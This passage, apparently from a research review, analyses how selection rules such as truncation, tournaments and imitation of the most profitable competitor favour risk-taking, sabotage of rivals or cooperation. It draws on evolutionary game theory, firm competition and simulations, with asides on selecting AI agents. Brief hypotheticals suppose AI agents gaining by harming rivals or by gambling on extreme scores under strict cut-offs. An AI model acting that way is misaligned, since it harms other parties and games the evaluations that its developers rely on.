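Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, x is the position of the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean, and i is the selection intensity, which measures how far the survivors' average lies above the population's. Variance helps when x is positive, which means fewer than half survive, and hurts when x is negative. The intensity i is nine times larger when a breeder keeps the top 10% than when the breeder removes the bottom 10%, so strict truncation also acts much faster. In the example above, it makes the population 99% risky in two generations, whereas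 ten rounds of removing the bottom 10% still leave about 15% risky agents. *Patterns of environmental variance across environments and traits in domestic cattle* (2020) gives the same reason why strong selection for a higher average might make a herd more variable, namely that the extreme animals breeders want tend to come from variable stock.

A fixed score threshold works in the same way. It favours risky agents if it lies above the average score that both types share, and safe agents if it lies below. One regime can also combine cut-offs that have opposite effects. In the arithmetic market described earlier, removing bankrupt agents penalises variance, while copying only the five most profitable survivors rewards it. Morsky and Bauch likewise found that when agents on a grid competed only with their neighbours, strict cut-offs favoured strategies with variable payoffs and lenient ones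 favoured steadier strategies.

Longer tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Linear Programming for Computing Equilibria Under Truncation Selection and Designing Defensive Strategies* (2025) assumes that each agent plays so many contests that only its expected payoff counts. If the agents in the example complete 100 independent tasks instead of one, both standard deviations shrink by a factor of ten, to 0.1 and 0.2. Safe agents then need an average score only 0.128 higher than that of risky agents to hold their share under a rule that keeps the top 10%. But if the two groups have equal averages, 86% of the survivors are still risky, because the risky agents' scores vary twice as much.

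All these figures assume that each agent's luck is independent. If agents of the same kind shared the same luck, they would all get the same score in a given round, and the kind with the higher score would fill the whole top 10%. With two kinds and equal average scores, the risky kind would do so only half the time.

### Separate luck and shared luck

Proportional selection has no cut-off, so extreme scores receive no special reward. In a large population where each agent's luck is independent, a kind's total number of offspring depends only on how many agents it has and their average score. The safe and risky agents above would each keep half of the population, once a constant is added to make the scores positive.

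Variance begins to matter when copies succeed and fail together. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares an individual that has two offspring, each of which has two of its own, with another that has three offspring, each of which has one. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the steady line has four grandchildren and the variable one has three. Reproduction multiplies, so the right average is the geometric mean, the constant number that would give the same total if it applied in every generation. For the variable line, this is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. A useful approximation is

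geometric mean ≈ average − variance ÷ (2 × average)

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose one kind of agent always leaves two copies, and another leaves three in a good round and one in a bad round, with equal chances. If good and bad rounds are independent across agents, a large group of the variable kind also averages two copies per agent and keeps its share. If all the variable agents have good and bad rounds together, a 50% share becomes 60% after a good round or 33% after a bad one. After ten good and ten bad rounds, in any order, it is about 5%.

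Frank warns that the slogan "selection maximises the geometric mean" misleads as often as it helps, because success depends on an agent's share of a limited population. To show how, Frank derives an approximation for the expected change in a type's share when the fluctuations are small, the average number of offspring is close to one and the two types' luck is unrelated. The type's share tends to rise if this quantity is larger for it than for its rival:

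average − share × correlation × variance

The correlation measures how closely the results of agents of the same type move together. When it is zero, variance has no effect and only the average matters. When it is one and each type makes up half of the population, the formula reduces to a comparison of geometric means. The penalty for variance also grows with a type's share of the population, so it is close to zero for a rare type.

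As a result, a variable type's share can rise on average even as the type heads for extinction. Suppose a good round now yields 3.3 copies instead of three. The variable type then averages 2.15 copies per round, with a geometric mean of 1.82. If it makes up 1% of the population, a good round raises its share to 1.64% and a bad one lowers it to 0.50%, for an average of 1.07%. But one good round and one bad round together multiply its numbers relative to the steady type by 0.825. In the long run, almost every population loses the variable type, while a few lucky runs keep its average share across repetitions up. When all copies share their luck, the geometric mean, rather than the expected share, therefore predicts which type usually wins.

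Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, shows that selection in a fixed environment favours the type with the most expected offspring. In a random environment, it favours a type that is more willing to take risks that strike individuals separately than risks that strike everyone at once. In one standard version of the result, described by Heller and Nehama, the fastest-growing type judges separate risks by their average outcome and shared risks by the average logarithm of the outcome. Random failures on a few tasks are separate risks for an agent, while a website layout change that makes all its copies fail is a shared risk.

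Even separate luck does not average out completely in a small population. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) studies a finite population divided into local groups, whose payoffs have small averages and variances. In this model, a strategy evolves more easily when the variance of its own payoffs falls or the variance of its rival's payoffs rises.

### When only the winner reproduces

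Copying only the best performer is the strictest possible cut-off. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, show that whether it produces risk-takers depends on how many agents compete for each prize. In their main model, an infinite population repeatedly splits into random groups of equal size. Each agent inherits one gamble from its parent. Only the agent with the highest result in each group reproduces, and its offspring replace the whole group.

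In groups of two, as when people copy anyone who did better, only the frequency of winning counts. Compare three gambles based on the paper's examples, all with an average of 1:

- A steady agent always scores 1.
- A frequent winner scores 1.5 with a probability of two thirds and otherwise 0.
- A long shot scores 2.5 with a probability of one third and otherwise 0.25.

The frequent winner beats the steady agent two thirds of the time and would displace it. The steady agent beats the long shot equally often, even though the long shot takes more risk. But the long shot beats the frequent winner five times out of nine, so none of the three is best against both others. Dekel and Scotchmer identify a mix of all three that stays constant if nothing disturbs it but leave open whether it is stable. Writing out the model's equations shows that the mix is unstable when agents compete in pairs, because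 a disturbed population moves around it in widening cycles.

Larger groups favour the long shot over the steady agent. In a group with k long shots, the chance that at least one scores 2.5 and wins is 1 − (2/3)^k. In groups of five or more, this exceeds the long shots' share of the group in every mixture, so they take over. More generally, one gamble "tail dominates" another if, for all levels above some score, it is at least as likely to exceed each level and more likely to exceed some of them. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, a gamble that tail dominates all the others takes over. A riskier gamble tail dominates a safer one with the same average, so the intuition about risk-takers is correct in this setting.

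Selection favors the better type less reliably when the whole population competes for one prize and the winner is the parent of everyone in the next generation, apart from occasional mutants. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chances and another scores 0 or 2 with equal chances. The first type is better because its low score is higher. But in a large population somebody almost always scores 2, so the low scores rarely affect who wins, and each type occupies the population about half of the time. If agents compete in random groups instead, some groups contain nobody who scored 2, and the better type gains ground there. When everyone competes together, a type will dominate if it can sometimes exceed its rival's highest possible score, provided that the population is large and mutation is rare. A developer who copies only the top entry on a long leaderboard could therefore retain an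 agent with severe failures as easily as one with mild failures, as long as their best scores match.

### Agents that choose their risks

Agents may also adjust their own risk when they know how the judges will choose. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that when all contestants can do this, the best choice, whatever the others do, is to take more risk if fewer than half win and less risk if more than half win. A contestant also gains by making its results less correlated with everyone else's when there are few winners, and more correlated when there are many.

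Strict selection can make the winners less able when contestants choose how much risk to take. In *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, Fang and Noe (2018) model contestants who are either strong or weak and can choose any distribution of non-negative scores whose average equals their ability. For example, if a strong contestant always scores 2, a weak one with an ability of 1 loses every time by playing safe, but wins almost half the time by gambling on a score slightly above 2 and accepting a zero when that fails. High standards strengthen the incentive to gamble, and Fang and Noe show that lower standards can increase the correlation between ability and selection. If there are enough applicants per place, the designer can also approve more applicants than there are places and choose among them by lottery, which reduces risk-taking without lowering the winners' expected quality.

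*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) is more favourable to strict contests. It shows that when contestants choose both their effort and their risk, giving the whole prize to the top performer maximises expected effort or output for a wide range of cost functions. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they evaluate contests against different goals. A developer who offers a single prize might get the most work out of competing agents but still learn little about which agent is best.

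Language models differ in their appetite for risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these differences cancelled out when each model played against copies of itself but led to unequal returns when different models competed. In mixed play, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of the time, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen won 8.1% and 12.1%. But GPT-5.4's advantage came from frequent small wins, not occasional large ones, so it does not fit the simple model of an agent that gains by taking long shots. The experiment also had no selection step, so it shows that models vary in ways a cut-off could act on, but not that a cut-off would favour the same model.

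### Harming rivals

An agent can improve its relative standing by raising its own score or by lowering other agents' scores. Suppose ten agents hold 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to destroy 2 of each rival's points. It now has 9 points and the others have 8, so it is ahead even though every agent has lost points. The table compares this with an attack in which the agent also gives up 1 point but destroys 2 points of only one rival's score.

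| | No attack | Attack on all nine rivals | Attack on one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share under proportional selection | 10% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Attacker's chance of surviving if the top half survives | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance that a random rival copies the attacker (pairwise imitation, b = 1) | 50% | 73% | 32% |

Under proportional selection, the attack benefits the attacker if rivals lose more points on average than the attacker does. If the attacker loses 1 point, an attack on a single rival must destroy more than 9 points when there are ten agents, and more than 999 when there are a thousand. The threshold rises with the number of agents because bystanders lose nothing. With ten agents, the eight bystanders keep their 10 points and overtake the attacker.

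Truncation makes a successful attack far more valuable, because a one-point lead is enough to guarantee survival. It also gives the other agents a reason to join in, because each attacker scores one point more than each non-attacker, however many agents attack. When five agents attack, they have 1 point each and the other five have none. With a fixed cut-off, the incentive to attack depends on where the cut-off is set. At 5 points, a single attack on all rivals gains nothing because everyone survives anyway. At 8.5, the same attack eliminates all nine rivals, and at 9.5 it eliminates the attacker too.

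Harming a rival can help an agent survive when survival depends on a direct comparison with that rival. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) modifies the replicator equation so that when two agents meet, the difference between their payoffs determines which one replaces the other. In one of the paper's hawk-dove games, two hawks get −0.5 each, two doves get 0.5 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 1 while the dove gets 0. Under the standard equation, the population settles at half hawks, with an average payoff of 0.25. Under the modified equation, hawks replace the doves they meet, and fights between hawks leave the number of hawks unchanged, so the doves disappear and the average payoff falls to −0.5.

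Direct comparison can change the outcome even when it has a small weight. Morgan and Steiglitz also mix the two equations and simulate a population of 1,000 in a game whose standard outcome is 667 hawks. Giving direct comparison a weight of 10% raises the number of hawks to 815, and at 20% every agent becomes a hawk. The main result assumes an infinite population, so the effect comes from the comparison group rather than from small numbers. An agent that sabotages one opponent gains more in a knockout tournament than in a ranking of thousands.

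### Firms that copy the most profitable firm

Economists have long used survival to justify the assumption that firms maximise profits. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, objects that a firm with market power may outlast its competitors by giving up some profit, if this reduces their profits by more. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, develops this idea in a model where a fixed number of firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Firms tend to copy the output of the most profitable firm, but with a small probability they try a different amount. In the long run, they all produce the competitive or "Walrasian" output, the amount that would maximise a firm's profit if it could not affect the price.

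Three firms have costs of 10 per unit and sell in a market where the price is 130 minus total output. If each produces 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. This is the Cournot equilibrium, where no firm can raise its own profit by changing its output alone. Now one firm raises its output to 40. The price falls to 30, so that firm earns 800 and the others earn 600 each. Its profit has fallen, but it is now the most profitable firm, so the others copy it. When all three produce 40, the price falls to 10, which equals the cost per unit, and no firm makes a profit.

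The firms cannot easily leave that outcome. If one cuts its output to 30, the price rises to 20 and it earns 300, but the others earn 400, so it copies them and returns to 40. If one raises its output to 50, the price falls to zero and it loses 500 while the others lose 400. Every firm earns the same margin per unit, so the largest producer does best when the price is above cost and worst when it is below. Price equal to cost is therefore the only outcome in which no firm can gain an advantage over the others by changing its output.

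The firms' loss is their customers' gain:

| Output per firm | Price | Total profit | Gain to consumers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a cartel) | 70 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 30 (Cournot equilibrium) | 40 | 2,700 | 4,050 | 6,750 |
| 40 (competitive output) | 10 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

Consumers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. Imitation has destroyed cooperation among the firms, but society as a whole is better off. Pricing agents that can no longer sustain a cartel cooperate less with each other, which benefits their users' customers.

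Sometimes no one benefits. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the theorem to a broader class of games that includes common resources and contests for a prize. Suppose lobbyists compete for a contract worth 100, and each has a chance of winning proportional to its spending. While their total spending is below 100, whoever spends most has the highest expected profit, so lobbyists who imitate the most profitable one raise their spending until the total reaches 100, the full value of the contract.

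The result also depends on what the firms compare. In the example, the firm that raised its output earned 800, while its two rivals earned 600. If firms also looked at many separate markets where each firm still earned 900, nobody would copy it. Memory has a similar effect, because firms that remember earning 900 in the previous round with an output of 30 have no reason to copy the firm that produced 40 and earned 800. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, finds that with at least one period of memory, every output between the Cournot and the competitive level can persist in the long run.

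The theorem also assumes that all firms have identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that if costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount recurs some fraction of the time. Competitive output still predicted the results of their laboratory markets well.

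## Computer simulations: which selection methods let cooperation and punishment evolve

Researchers can simulate a social dilemma, change only the selection rule and count how often cooperation evolves. In a large, well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over under truncation, ranking and proportional selection alike. The selection rule makes a large difference in simulations where agents tend to meet their own kind, compete with neighbours on a grid or can punish one another.

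### Five selection methods in one prisoner's dilemma

In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) compared the five methods that programmers most often use to turn scores into offspring. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector for life and earns its score in a single encounter. A cooperator earns B if its partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects, while a defector earns B + C if its partner cooperates and C if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own score by C and raises its partner's by B, which is larger than C. With probability r an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The paper calls r relatedness because relatives tend to behave alike, but the model only requires that agents meet their own type more often than by chance, so it would also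 fit AI agents that often deal with copies of themselves.

The methods include proportional selection and truncation, which keeps a fixed share t of the agents. Rank selection gives each agent offspring in proportion to its position in the ranking. A mixed method truncates, then lets the survivors reproduce in proportion to their scores. Tournament selection draws s agents at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full.

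For each method, Lichocki and colleagues derived two limits on r in an infinite population:

| Method | A few cooperators spread among defectors if r is above | A few defectors spread among cooperators if r is below | Both limits when B = 3 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | C/B | C/B | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Rank | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Truncation | t | 1 − t | 0.8 and 0.2 if t = 0.8; 0.2 and 0.8 if t = 0.2 |
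| Truncation, then proportional | t × C/B | 1 − t × B/(B + C) | 0.27 and 0.4 if t = 0.8; 0.07 and 0.85 if t = 0.2 |
| Tournament | 1/s | 1 − 1/s | 0.5 and 0.5 if s = 2; 0.2 and 0.8 if s = 5 |

Under proportional selection, only a strategy's average score affects whether it spreads. Cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, which raises their average by r × B relative to the defectors'. Cooperating lowers it by C, so cooperators spread if r is above C/B.

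Under truncation, by contrast, a few cooperators among many defectors spread if r is above t. Nearly every defector meets another defector, earns C, and survives with probability t. A cooperator that meets another cooperator earns B, more than almost anyone else, while one that meets a defector earns 0 and comes last. A cooperator therefore survives only if it meets another cooperator, which happens with probability r. A few defectors among many cooperators spread if 1 − r is above t, because a defector meets a cooperator with probability 1 − r and then earns more than nearly everyone else.

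The same reasoning gives the limits for tournament and rank selection. In tournament selection, an agent enters s tournaments on average, and a cooperator with a cooperating partner wins nearly all of them, so cooperators average r × s offspring while defectors average one. In rank selection, a rare cooperator ranks either at the top or at the bottom, while the defectors tie in the middle, so it needs to rank at the top more than half the time for cooperation to spread.

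The benefit B does not affect the limits for ranking, plain truncation or tournaments, because the four possible scores stay in the same order however large B is. Under proportional selection, the limit falls from 0.91 to 0.2 as B rises from 1.1 to 5 with C fixed at 1. A designer who made cooperation more productive would therefore get more of it under proportional selection, but not under the three rank-based methods.

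Strict truncation helps whichever type is rare because it favours risk-takers. The rare type's scores lie at the two extremes, and only the upper extreme matters under a strict cut-off. If t is 0.2 and r is between 0.2 and 0.8, each type can spread when rare, so the two coexist. If t is 0.8, neither can spread when rare over the same range of r, so whichever type starts out common stays common.

Lichocki and colleagues tested these limits by simulating populations of 1,000 agents over 1,000 generations, with a mutation rate of one in a thousand. They ran 11 versions of the five methods under 2,040 combinations of B and r, 30 times each. The results matched the limits closely. The largest discrepancies occurred where mutation let cooperation take over at a slightly lower r than predicted, such as 0.78 instead of 0.8.

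Cooperation evolved over a wide range of conditions when selection was strict, and the paper suggests that it may originate more easily in harsh environments. That conclusion depends on every run having started with only defectors. Under lenient truncation (t = 0.8), defectors persist until r reaches 0.8, but a population that starts with cooperators keeps them at any r above 0.2. Under strict truncation (t = 0.2), defectors can invade a cooperative population until r reaches 0.8. Lenient truncation is therefore safer for a developer whose agents already cooperate.

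The populations settled except under the two truncation methods with t at 0.2 and r between 0.25 and 0.5. Lichocki and colleagues attribute the instability to chance, because only a fifth of the agents became parents. Overshooting, as in hawk-dove, is probably also part of the cause. In an infinite population under plain truncation with r at 0.3, the two types do equally well when 29% of agents cooperate, but a population that starts at 35% goes to 20%, then 43%, then 14%. The same calculation gives a stable mix when r exceeds 0.4.

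The methods differ only because each agent is scored on one encounter, so luck in drawing a partner can put an agent at the top of the ranking. If each agent's score were its average over very many encounters, every cooperator would outscore every defector whenever r × B exceeded C, whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, and all five methods would favour cooperation under that same condition.

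### Truncation on a grid

In the grid simulations of Morsky and Bauch, similar agents tend to meet because offspring stay near their parents. The 50-by-50 grid has edges that wrap around, and about half of the agents start as cooperators. Each turn, every agent plays its four neighbours and receives its average payoff plus some random noise. Each cell then takes the strategy of either its occupant or one of the four neighbours. The choice is random among the best one, two, three or four of these five agents under a relative cut-off, and among those that reached a set score under a fixed cut-off. Morsky and Bauch averaged 50 runs of 100 turns for each set of payoffs and used the pairwise imitation rule for comparison.

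A stricter relative cut-off raised cooperation in the stag hunt and lowered it in hawk-dove. The payoffs given earlier for these games show why. An agent's average score, without the noise, depends on how many of its neighbours cooperate:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: cooperator | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: defector | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
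| Hawk-dove: cooperator | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Hawk-dove: defector | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

In the stag hunt, cooperators have both the highest and the lowest scores. Copying the best of five favours cooperators surrounded by other cooperators, whereas dropping only the worst of five mostly removes cooperators surrounded by defectors. In hawk-dove, defectors have both the highest and the lowest scores, so copying the best favours defectors and dropping only the worst mostly removes them. Switching between these rules made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, except when its payoffs were close to those of the stag hunt or hawk-dove.

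Relative truncation generally produced more cooperation than pairwise imitation, however strict the cut-off was. But Morsky and Bauch ran the imitation rule at a selection strength of 1, which is weak when score gaps are as small as those in the table. The two rules therefore differed in selection strength as well as form, and both may have contributed to the difference in cooperation.

Morsky and Bauch also let neighbours swap places. When agents moved after scoring but before copying, cooperation rose under both relative truncation and pairwise imitation, because a cooperator could earn a high score among cooperators and carry it into a group of low-scoring defectors. When they moved before scoring, defectors entered groups of cooperators, exploited them and spread, and cooperation fell. With a fixed cut-off, moving after scoring barely helped cooperators, because a score far above the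 cut-off gave no more advantage than one just above it.

### How a fixed cut-off can empty the grid

Under a fixed threshold, a cell becomes empty if nobody in its neighbourhood reaches the threshold. When Morsky and Bauch set the threshold well below zero, defectors nearly always reached it, because a defector earns 0 even among other defectors. Only exploited cooperators fell short, so raising the threshold reduced cooperation.

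A threshold between 0 and 1 also removes defectors. At 0.5, a defector surrounded by defectors usually fails and a cooperator surrounded by cooperators usually passes. Cooperation was more common at this threshold than at 0. Cooperators and defectors even coexisted under some prisoner's dilemma payoffs. But defectors can push the cooperators next to them below the threshold. If the last cooperators disappear, the defectors have nobody left to exploit, earn 0 and fail too. Extinction in this range happened mainly in the prisoner's dilemma and was more common when agents moved before scoring. With a threshold well above 1, every population died out because even full cooperation didn't earn enough to pass.

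Making exploitation less harmful to its victims could reduce cooperation. When the threshold was 1, agents moved before scoring, and a defector received 2 against a cooperator, cooperation did best if the exploited cooperator received about 0.5. At that payoff, the population crashed at first, then the defectors died out and the surviving cooperators refilled the grid. If exploited cooperators received much less, they often died in the crash too. If they received more, the crash was milder and some defectors survived, which kept both cooperation and the total population down. Morsky and Bauch compare this to predators and prey.

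A higher threshold also narrows the range of mixtures that can last when agents aren't on a grid. In a hawk-dove game that Zhang and Morsky simulated, the payoffs imply that both types can survive a threshold of 5 if at most 57% of the agents are hawks. At a threshold of 12, that limit falls to 30%.

### Axelrod's norms game

Agents in these models cannot punish anyone. Axelrod's 1986 norms game adds punishment, which makes a norm in the full sense possible. It has 20 agents, each with a boldness and a vengefulness between 0 and 1. When an agent has a chance to defect, the program draws a random probability of being seen, and the agent defects if its boldness is higher than that probability. Defecting earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Every agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, and each punishment takes 9 points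 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

After four rounds, agents whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies. Those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Each of the six bits that encode an agent's character then has a 1% chance of mutating.

Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, so agents that leave it to others do better. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended differently, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse, leaving agents with high boldness and low vengefulness. A second version added a metanorm, under which agents can also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. The punished agent again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2, and the same vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. All five runs of this version ended with a norm against defection.

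Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without metanorms the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With metanorms the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but by the end it had collapsed in almost 70% of the runs.

Eliminating defection leaves the norm vulnerable. When nobody defects, agents that would punish earn the same scores as agents that would not, so selection no longer maintains vengefulness and its level drifts at random. If vengefulness happens to be low when a mutation produces a bold agent, that agent defects unpunished and its copies take over. Even before defection disappears entirely, the only defections left are unlikely to be seen, so an agent that ignores one keeps the points it would have lost by punishing and is unlikely to be caught ignoring it. Restoring the norm is harder, because a lone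 vengeful agent among defectors loses points by punishing all of them.

The same problem could arise in AI testing. If no agent misbehaves during the tests, developers can't use the scores to select the agents that would report misbehaviour.

### The norms game under other selection rules

Galan and Izquierdo repeated the metanorms game with the same payoffs but three other selection rules: tournaments between two random agents, roulette-wheel selection, and truncation at the average score. The norm collapsed more easily under all three, and under tournaments the long-run probability that it had collapsed was close to one.

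They explain the difference by noise. The four rules differ in how unevenly they copy agents whose scores are nearly the same. Under Axelrod's rule, agents within one standard deviation of the average leave exactly one copy each, so much of the population passes unchanged into the next generation. A tournament between two agents with equal scores is decided at random, so some agents leave several copies and others none. In a population of 20, a few such generations can remove most of the vengeful agents while nobody is defecting.

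Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model*, found that much of the collapse under Axelrod's rule came from how ties were handled. Axelrod had not made clear what to do when all 20 scores are equal, which is common once defection has stopped. Galan and Izquierdo's program copied every agent twice and randomly deleted half the copies. In one step, average vengefulness could fall from 0.71 to 0.55 even though no agent had outscored another. When Mahmoud and colleagues instead copied each tied agent once, only 128 of 1,000 runs ended in collapse.

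The mutation rate also affects how soon the norm collapses. Galan and Izquierdo found that cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 sped up the collapse, because vengefulness could drift for longer before a mutation reintroduced defection and tested the norm. Mahmoud and colleagues, who treated ties differently, saw 20 of 50 runs collapse within 400,000 generations at a rate of 0.001, but none at 0.0001. In smaller sets of ten runs, collapse was most frequent at around 0.005. If tied agents leave one copy each, vengefulness can change only by mutation while nobody defects, so the norm lasts a long time when mutations are very rare. It won't last forever, because mutation can eventually take the population from any state to any other, as Galan and Izquierdo show.

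Changing the payoffs had effects as large as changing the selection rule. In one round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting, but can lose up to 171 through punishment for defecting and 3,078 through punishment for failing to punish (metanorm punishment). When Galan and Izquierdo divided the losses from metanorm punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run. Agents defected more often, so those that failed to punish were caught more often, and vengefulness stayed high. This works only because one trait, vengefulness, controls both kinds of punishment. If separate traits controlled them, agents could follow the norm while avoiding the losses from enforcing it, and Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm would survive in the long run.

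### Who competes for a place on a network

On Morsky and Bauch's grid, agents both played and competed with their neighbours. A network model can separate the two, so that agents play only with neighbours but compete with the whole population. Ohtsuki and colleagues (2006) showed that this can decide whether selection favours cooperation at all. In their model each agent has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour a benefit b. Scores have only a weak influence on who reproduces, and the population changes one agent at a time in one of three ways:

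- Under birth-death updating, the whole population competes to reproduce, with chances proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent.
- Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, again in proportion to fitness.
- Under imitation updating, a random agent chooses between its own strategy and those of its neighbours in proportion to fitness.

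According to the summary in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, cooperation prevails under death-birth updating if b/c is above k and under imitation if b/c is above k + 2. Defection always prevails under birth-death updating.

A ring, where each agent has two neighbours, shows where these thresholds come from. Suppose b is 3, c is 1, and a long block of cooperators borders a long block of defectors. The cooperator at the border earns 1 and the cooperator behind it earns 4. The defector at the border earns 3 and the defector behind it earns 0.

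Under birth-death updating, the border between cooperators and defectors moves when the cooperator or defector next to it reproduces and replaces the other. The defector has the higher payoff, so defectors tend to advance. A larger benefit does not change this, because both agents receive it from exactly one cooperating neighbour, and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others.

Under death-birth updating, the last cooperator and the first defector never compete directly. If the first defector dies, the last cooperator, with a payoff of 1, competes for the empty place with a defector whose payoff is 0. If the last cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it, with a payoff of 4, competes with the first defector, whose payoff is 3. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases, and in general whenever the benefit b is more than twice the cost c.

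Under imitation, an agent also considers its present strategy. When the first defector reconsiders, it compares its own payoff of 3 with its neighbours' payoffs of 1 and 0. The cooperator's 1 is below the average of the three, so defectors keep the advantage. On the ring, cooperators gain the advantage only if b is more than four times c.

The order of death and birth matters because it determines who competes with whom. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers two further versions, in which fitness affects the chance of dying rather than reproducing. If a random agent reproduces first and its neighbours then compete to avoid replacement, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. If the whole population competes to avoid death and a random neighbour fills the gap, selection never favours cooperation. In these models, selection can therefore favour cooperation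 only when fitness affects the second step, where neighbours compete. Since all these versions use proportional selection or a close relative of it, the difference comes from which agents are compared, not from the selection rule. For AI agents, users who choose among their colleagues' assistants create local competition, while a developer who ranks all deployed agents together creates global competition.

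*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that birth-death updating, in which competition is global, never favours cooperation when selection is weak and everyone has the same number of neighbours. This holds for any starting arrangement, including one that groups cooperators together.

Even with local competition, cooperation is hard to evolve in well-connected populations. If each agent has 50 neighbours, each benefit must be worth more than 50 times its cost. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that the threshold is roughly the average number of neighbours if all agents update their strategies equally often. This threshold falls if the best-connected agents update less often than the others and rises if they update more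 often.

### Selection strength in repeated games

Agents that meet the same partner repeatedly can make their cooperation conditional on how that partner behaves. Li, Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated 100 agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one of ten strategies, from unconditional defection to "tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections in a row. Agents carried out the wrong action 2% of the time. The selection rule was proportional selection with an exponent β, where 1 is the ordinary form and higher values come closer to copying only the best. Li and colleagues tried six values, with eight runs for each:

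| β | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 79% | 82% | 81% | 73% | 81% | 78% |
| Reported spread, in percentage points | 3 | 2 | 2 | 21 | 4 | 11 |

Li and colleagues conclude that moderate selection is best for cooperation and that strong selection makes the outcome unstable. Eight runs are too few to establish either claim, and in their methods section they call for at least 50. The low average at a selection strength of 4 could come from a single run in which cooperation collapsed, since seven runs with 80% cooperation and one with 20% would give almost exactly the reported average and spread. At a strength of 6, cooperation was back to 81% with little variation. The paper labels the spread a standard error, but it is presumably a standard deviation, because the spread at a strength of 4 is more than 17 points and eight cooperation rates that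 average 73% cannot have a standard error that large.

The selection formula also has a problem. It subtracts the average from each agent's score, adds 0.01, and raises the result to the power β. For most agents below the average, the number being raised is negative, so at β = 2 an agent far below the average would leave about as many offspring as one equally far above it. The program presumably handled negative values some other way, so the exact rule behind the results is uncertain.

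If selection strength really had little effect on cooperation, the starting population is a likely reason. Seven of the ten strategies respond to what the partner does, and all ten began at about the same frequency. Conditional cooperators therefore made up about 70% of the first generation, enough to earn more from one another than unconditional defectors could earn by exploiting the rest. Stronger selection then speeds up their spread without changing its direction.

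## Breeding experiments: selecting individuals or groups

In the simulations above, each agent survived or disappeared based on its own score. A developer can instead score teams and keep or drop each team as a whole, much as a poultry breeder can select whole cages of hens.

### Selection between groups and within groups

Of the two groups of four compared earlier in the public goods game, one has three contributors and the other has one, so half of the eight agents contribute. The contributors earn 5 points in total and the non-contributors earn 7. Proportional selection among individuals therefore reduces the contributors' share from 50% to 41.7%.

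Two opposite effects produce this fall. The group with three contributors earns 7 of the 12 points, and if all its members shared that success equally, the contributors' share would rise by 4.2 percentage points. But contributors earn one point less than the other members of their own group, which lowers their share by 12.5 points. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes the same split for any trait. When groups are equal in size and offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reads:

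average score × change in contributors' share = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

A covariance measures how far two quantities, here contributing and scoring, rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.0625 between groups and −0.1875 within them, for a total of −0.125. Dividing this by the average score of 1.5 shows that the share of contributors falls by 8.3 percentage points. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents, with separate terms for selection among each.

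The table shows the contributors' share after one generation for three ways of grouping the same eight agents, with ties broken at random.

| Contributors in each group | Individuals, proportional | Individuals, top half survives | Groups, proportional | Groups, better one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 33% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | 42% | 38% | 54% | 75% |
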